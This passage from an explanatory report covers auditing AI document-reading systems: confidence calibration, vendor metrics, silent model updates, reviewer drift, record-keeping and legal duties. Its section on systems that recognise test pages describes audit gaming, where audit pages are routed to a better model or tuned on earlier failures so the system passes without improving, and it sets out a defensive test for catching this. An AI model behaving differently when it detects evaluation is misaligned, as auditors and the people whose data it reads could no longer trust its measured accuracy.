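The insurer cut its review workload by nearly 50% and set up new forms 75% faster than with its previous systems. The service correctly identified the type of more than 97% of pages, which is a different task from reading them. Filcik credits the result to calibrating the scores on representative documents and using them and the page links to choose what people review.

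That is a sensible design, but an operator can halve its review queue without better scores. In the 1,000-question example, staff check 200 answers. If the operator of the tolerable system accepts a random half of those without checking them, the workload falls by 50%, but 40 more wrong answers enter the database and selective risk rises from 10% to 13.3%. The insurer may have done much better than this, but an outsider can't tell from the workload figure. They would need selective risk before and after the change, the test documents, and separate results for each document type and level of scan quality.

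According to its transparency note, Microsoft prepares its own test documents, uses no customer data, and covers finance more thoroughly than medicine. In the August guide, it compared models on 71 document types, with an average of 3.35 pages per document. Average accuracy over that many types can hide a serious failure on one of them. If a system got 96% of values right on 70 types and 50% on the last, its average would still be 95.4%.

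Filcik (2026), in *Content Understanding adds GPT-6.1, 6, and 5.6*, reports extraction accuracy for the models added in November, including 95.95% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.74% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In a separate evaluation of the service's preview version, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher, with 96.06% to GPT-6 Astra's 95.58%. A language model judged whether each value matched the expected one, so a slight bias toward one model's formatting could explain differences this small. These figures measure the accuracy of the extracted values, not of the confidence scores.

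### What other providers publish

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published results broken down by document design, at least for identity cards. Its *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* describes a November 2022 release that reads US driver's licences and passports. On an internal set of licences from all 50 states, the lowest F1 for any state was 95%, and the lowest for any group defined by age, veteran status or length of surname was 99%. Card design therefore seems to have affected F1 more than these characteristics of the holder did.

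AWS created its reference labels by having a person correct the field names and values. If that person started from machine output, plausible misreadings could have survived in the labels. AWS also explains that a customer's results may differ from its own because image quality varies. A security desk with a document scanner gets sharp, well-lit images, while a recruiter who asks people to hold their licence up to a webcam gets images with blur, glare and fingers in the frame.

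Google leaves the measurement to the customer. Google Cloud's *Evaluate performance* explains how its Document AI service compares extracted values with a test set that the customer has labelled. By default, it picks the confidence threshold with the highest F1 on that test set. This can be a poor choice for an operator that wants few errors, as the tolerable system from the 1,000-question example shows:

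| | Accept every answer | Accept 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of accepted answers that are right) | 84% | 90% |
| Recall (share of all fields answered correctly and accepted) | 84% | 72% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 160 | 80 |

F1 counts a correct answer sent to a person for review as a miss, so it favours accepting everything, and twice as many errors get through. Customers can change the threshold themselves, but they can't tell from Google's monitoring dashboard whether they should, because it tracks the number of pages and the processing time but not accuracy.

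Some vendors warn customers against relying too heavily on confidence scores. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, describes its confidence levels as a measure of how familiar the input is to the model and "NOT true probability estimates". A model can still misread a digit in a familiar layout. Box, a file-storage company, cautions that even a very high score doesn't guarantee a correct value.

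### The US tax agency's missing test records

Inspectors of public bodies can only examine what the agency has written down. In September 2026, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on data-quality checks for AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), one of the five use cases examined had documents describing how the agency tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents.

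IRS managers told the inspectors that they had completed the checks but had not prioritised documenting them or standardising the procedure. Without records, a later auditor can't tell whether the system passed a test, failed it, or never took it. The agency agreed with the recommendations and promised to complete impact assessments for its high-impact systems.

Five cases are too few to show how common the problem is, and the findings concern data for AI systems in general, not confidence in document reading. Outsiders can't easily collect the missing evidence. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt as research.

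### Pennsylvania's upload checker

A document checker for food assistance in Pennsylvania has a much narrower job than most assistants. It checks whether an applicant's upload is legible and of the right type, then extracts key fields for a caseworker to review. Its developer, Nava PBC, built it in six weeks after a new federal law pressed states to reduce payment errors, according to *Six Weeks to Launch*, a Civic Tech Chat podcast episode that Nava sponsored. Nava has since adapted the tool for a Maryland pilot that was due to go statewide by December 2026.

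The tool contains no eligibility rules, and applicants can opt out or submit a document it has flagged as unreadable. This limits the harm from a wrong flag. Letting applicants submit flagged documents could also help an auditor, because caseworkers can record whether those documents were readable. But applicants may be more likely to override a flag when it is wrong, so these documents would probably make the tool look worse than it is.

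Nava's staff warn that "Confidence does not mean accuracy" and discuss how to stop caseworkers from relying too much on the scores. The show notes give no error rates. The code is open source, so an auditor could install a copy and send it test documents, but the results would depend on the Amazon models and document definitions that each state uses.

The official payment error rate that prompted the project is based on a good method for finding the right answer. States re-examine a random sample of cases, which can include interviewing the household and checking income with outside sources, and federal reviewers then re-check part of the sample. This can reveal errors that nobody could find by looking at the scan, such as a genuine payslip from a job the applicant has left. But the rate measures wrong payments, so it counts a misread payslip only if the misreading leads to a wrong payment,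 and it includes mistakes unrelated to reading documents. An agency could get a reading error rate from the same reviews by having reviewers record whether each extracted field matched the page.

### Models that change behind the same name

A valid test result describes the system on the day of the test, and providers update their models often. Google Cloud's *Managing processor versions* explains that Google retires a version six months after releasing its replacement. If the operator hasn't specified a version, its requests move to the new default automatically.

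Specifying a model version doesn't always prevent the model from changing. Google Cloud's *Document AI release notes* record that in April 2025 Google redirected requests for two retired versions to a newer model, including requests for variants that customers had trained on their own documents. A customer that had tested its own variant but missed the notice would have started receiving answers from a model it had never tested.

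A provider can also change a model without changing its name. In October 2024, Google announced that it had "internally upgraded" two versions whose identifiers carried dates from May and August of that year. A log of version identifiers would not show this change. Google also updated the OCR used for labelling and advised customers to relabel their training and evaluation documents. AWS likewise updated the text-detection model behind two existing Textract interfaces (*Amazon Textract announces accuracy and feature updates to DetectDocumentText and AnalyzeDocument APIs*, 2025). The update improved the reading of low-resolution pages and of similar characters such as "0" and "O".

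Updates like these probably reduce errors overall, but they can leave the operator's thresholds out of date. In June 2026, Microsoft advised customers to run a new model alongside the old one before switching.

The way a system produces confidence scores can change over time. Microsoft's 2025 transparency note describes a language model assigning the scores, while Filcik's 2026 account describes a separate confidence model. An auditor should therefore not assume that a score of 0.90 meant the same thing in both years.

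Mixing answers from different versions of a system can hide a decline in accuracy. Suppose half of the 800 answers at confidence 0.95 came from a version that was right 98% of the time, and the other half came from its replacement, which is right 82% of the time. Together the answers are 90% accurate, as they are for the tolerable system, but the version now in use has a selective risk of 18%.

Frequent updates also limit how much an auditor can learn about any one version. Microsoft added its November models three months after the previous set. An operator that switched to each new set and randomly checked 40 accepted answers a week would check about 520 per version. Even if none were wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate for accepted answers would be about 0.6%.

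### Changes the operator makes

The operator can change the assistant without changing the model. In Azure Content Understanding, the operator writes a description of each field, and Baeke explains that this description works as the prompt. Replacing "the invoice total" with "the amount due" therefore changes the question the system answers. Baeke's code also replaces the whole set of definitions under the same name, so the name alone doesn't identify which definitions the system used. Microsoft's ready-made invoice definitions can also change between versions of the service.

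Thresholds change for ordinary reasons, such as a backlog at the end of the month. If an operator lowers its threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 for a week, every answer in the 1,000-question example goes straight to the database. A log that records only "accepted" or "reviewed" would show fewer reviews but not why. Box also notes that its suggested thresholds may change as it gathers more test data.

### New forms and tired reviewers

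The documents a system reads change even when its operator changes nothing. AWS estimates that US states redesign their driver's licences about every five years, or about ten new designs a year across the 50 states. It recommends periodic retesting because a change in customers' images can affect results as much as a change to the service.

LandingAI advises customers to store confidence scores and watch their distribution, since a sudden drop for one document type may mean a new template or worse scans. This takes little work and requires no labels. But it won't catch errors the assistant makes confidently, such as reporting the subtotal on a redesigned invoice as the total, because the scores don't drop.

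Reviewers' behavior also changes. After months of approving correct values, staff may start approving answers without checking them, which makes the assistant appear to have improved in the log. Suppose staff used to correct 80 of the 200 low-confidence answers and now correct 20. It may be that only 20 are now wrong, or that 80 are still wrong and staff miss 60 of them.

A second check can show whether staff are missing errors or the assistant has improved. The auditor randomly selects 60 of the 180 answers that staff approved and has someone else check them against the page without seeing the first reviewer's decision. About 20 will be wrong if staff missed 60 errors, and almost none if the assistant has improved. Review times are a warning sign that takes less work to check. A median of four seconds for a field that takes twenty to find suggests that reviewers aren't looking, although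 a highlighted box does make checking faster.

### Records an auditor needs

An auditor can separate these explanations only if the operator kept the right records at the time.

| What may have changed | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model | Versions of the OCR, extraction and confidence models for each answer, the provider's notices, and repeated results on a fixed set of pages |
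| The questions | The full field descriptions and prompts, with the dates they were in force |
| The threshold | The original score for each answer, and the threshold for each field with its dates |
| The documents | The page image as the system received it, with its source, document type and resolution |
| The reviewers | The value before and after review, who reviewed it, how long it took, and why it was selected |

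Of these records, only the fixed set of pages can reveal a change the provider hasn't announced. The operator runs the same 200 pages every week and compares the answers and scores with the previous week's. If 30 answers change when 2 or 3 normally do, the operator can tell that something has changed without knowing the right answers.

Page images are the most sensitive item and the hardest to do without. AWS notes that reviewers and auditors can use the page number and box around each value to check it against the original document. They can't do this after the operator deletes the original. Where privacy rules require deletion, the operator could keep a random sample of pages under stricter access, as long as it draws the sample before anyone knows which answers were wrong.

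The log should also keep the assistant's first answer separate from any automatic correction. In June 2026, Google added a preview feature that uses rules to validate and correct extracted data. If an operator stores only the corrected value, an auditor can't tell how confident the assistant was in the value it originally read.

### When the system recognises the test

Audit pages are often easy to recognise. They may arrive from a new account, carry artificial blur or grey boxes, or come from invented suppliers. A system that treats audit pages differently could pass an audit and still fail on ordinary invoices.

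An operator needs very little engineering to treat the auditor's pages differently from the rest. Microsoft's August guide shows that a customer can choose the model for each request, so an operator could send the auditor's pages to an expensive model and everything else to a cheap one. An operator with good intentions can also skew the audit. Azure Content Understanding lets customers add documents with labelled answers as examples, and Filcik reports that five such examples raised GPT-6 Luna's extraction accuracy from 91.82% to 94.16%. If the operator adds the pages that failed last year's audit, the assistant may do well on those pages this year without improving on any others.

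The auditor can test without labels whether the system treats audit submissions differently from normal work. The auditor takes 200 pages that the assistant has already processed in normal work and resubmits them through the audit account. If the answers or scores differ by more than they do between ordinary repeat runs, the system treats the two routes differently. Both runs have to use the same model version, and the operator may have to switch off its filter for duplicate invoices.

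New test pages should also go in through the ordinary route, mixed with real ones. Someone at the operator has to know which pages are tests, or the accounts department might pay an invented invoice, but that person should not be on the team that maintains the assistant. The maintainers see the weekly fixed set constantly, so a good result on it shouldn't count as evidence of accuracy.

### Legal duties and access

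The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties only to high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness. A tool that reads a company's supplier invoices would not normally qualify. Even in the listed areas, the Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task and don't profile people. Its preamble's examples include turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents. Many document-reading assistants could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, although one that also recommends whether to grant a benefit would have a much weaker case for exemption.

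The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The design must also let people oversee the system and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

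These duties would help an auditor but leave gaps. A provider could state an F1 score without any calibration figure. The general logging rule doesn't specifically require confidence scores, thresholds or page images. The six-month log retention period may also be too short when an error is discovered only at the end of the financial year.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU's data-protection law already requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, which covers a misread date of birth but not a misread price for printer paper.

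A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, complete impact assessments and continue monitoring it. The inspector general recommended that the IRS follow these requirements. The memorandum doesn't bind private insurers or state agencies. Microsoft's transparency note advises against uses that could affect people's access to insurance, credit or welfare benefits, and suggests meaningful human review to reduce the risk. The note is advice to customers and isn't legally binding.

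Authorities that enforce the AI Act can demand documentation and logs for high-risk systems. An independent auditor has no such general right and usually relies on a contract with the operator. The operator may not have all the records, since the provider controls the model and may not record or disclose internal upgrades. The contract should name the records to keep and start before the period under audit, because nobody can later reconstruct a threshold that wasn't logged.
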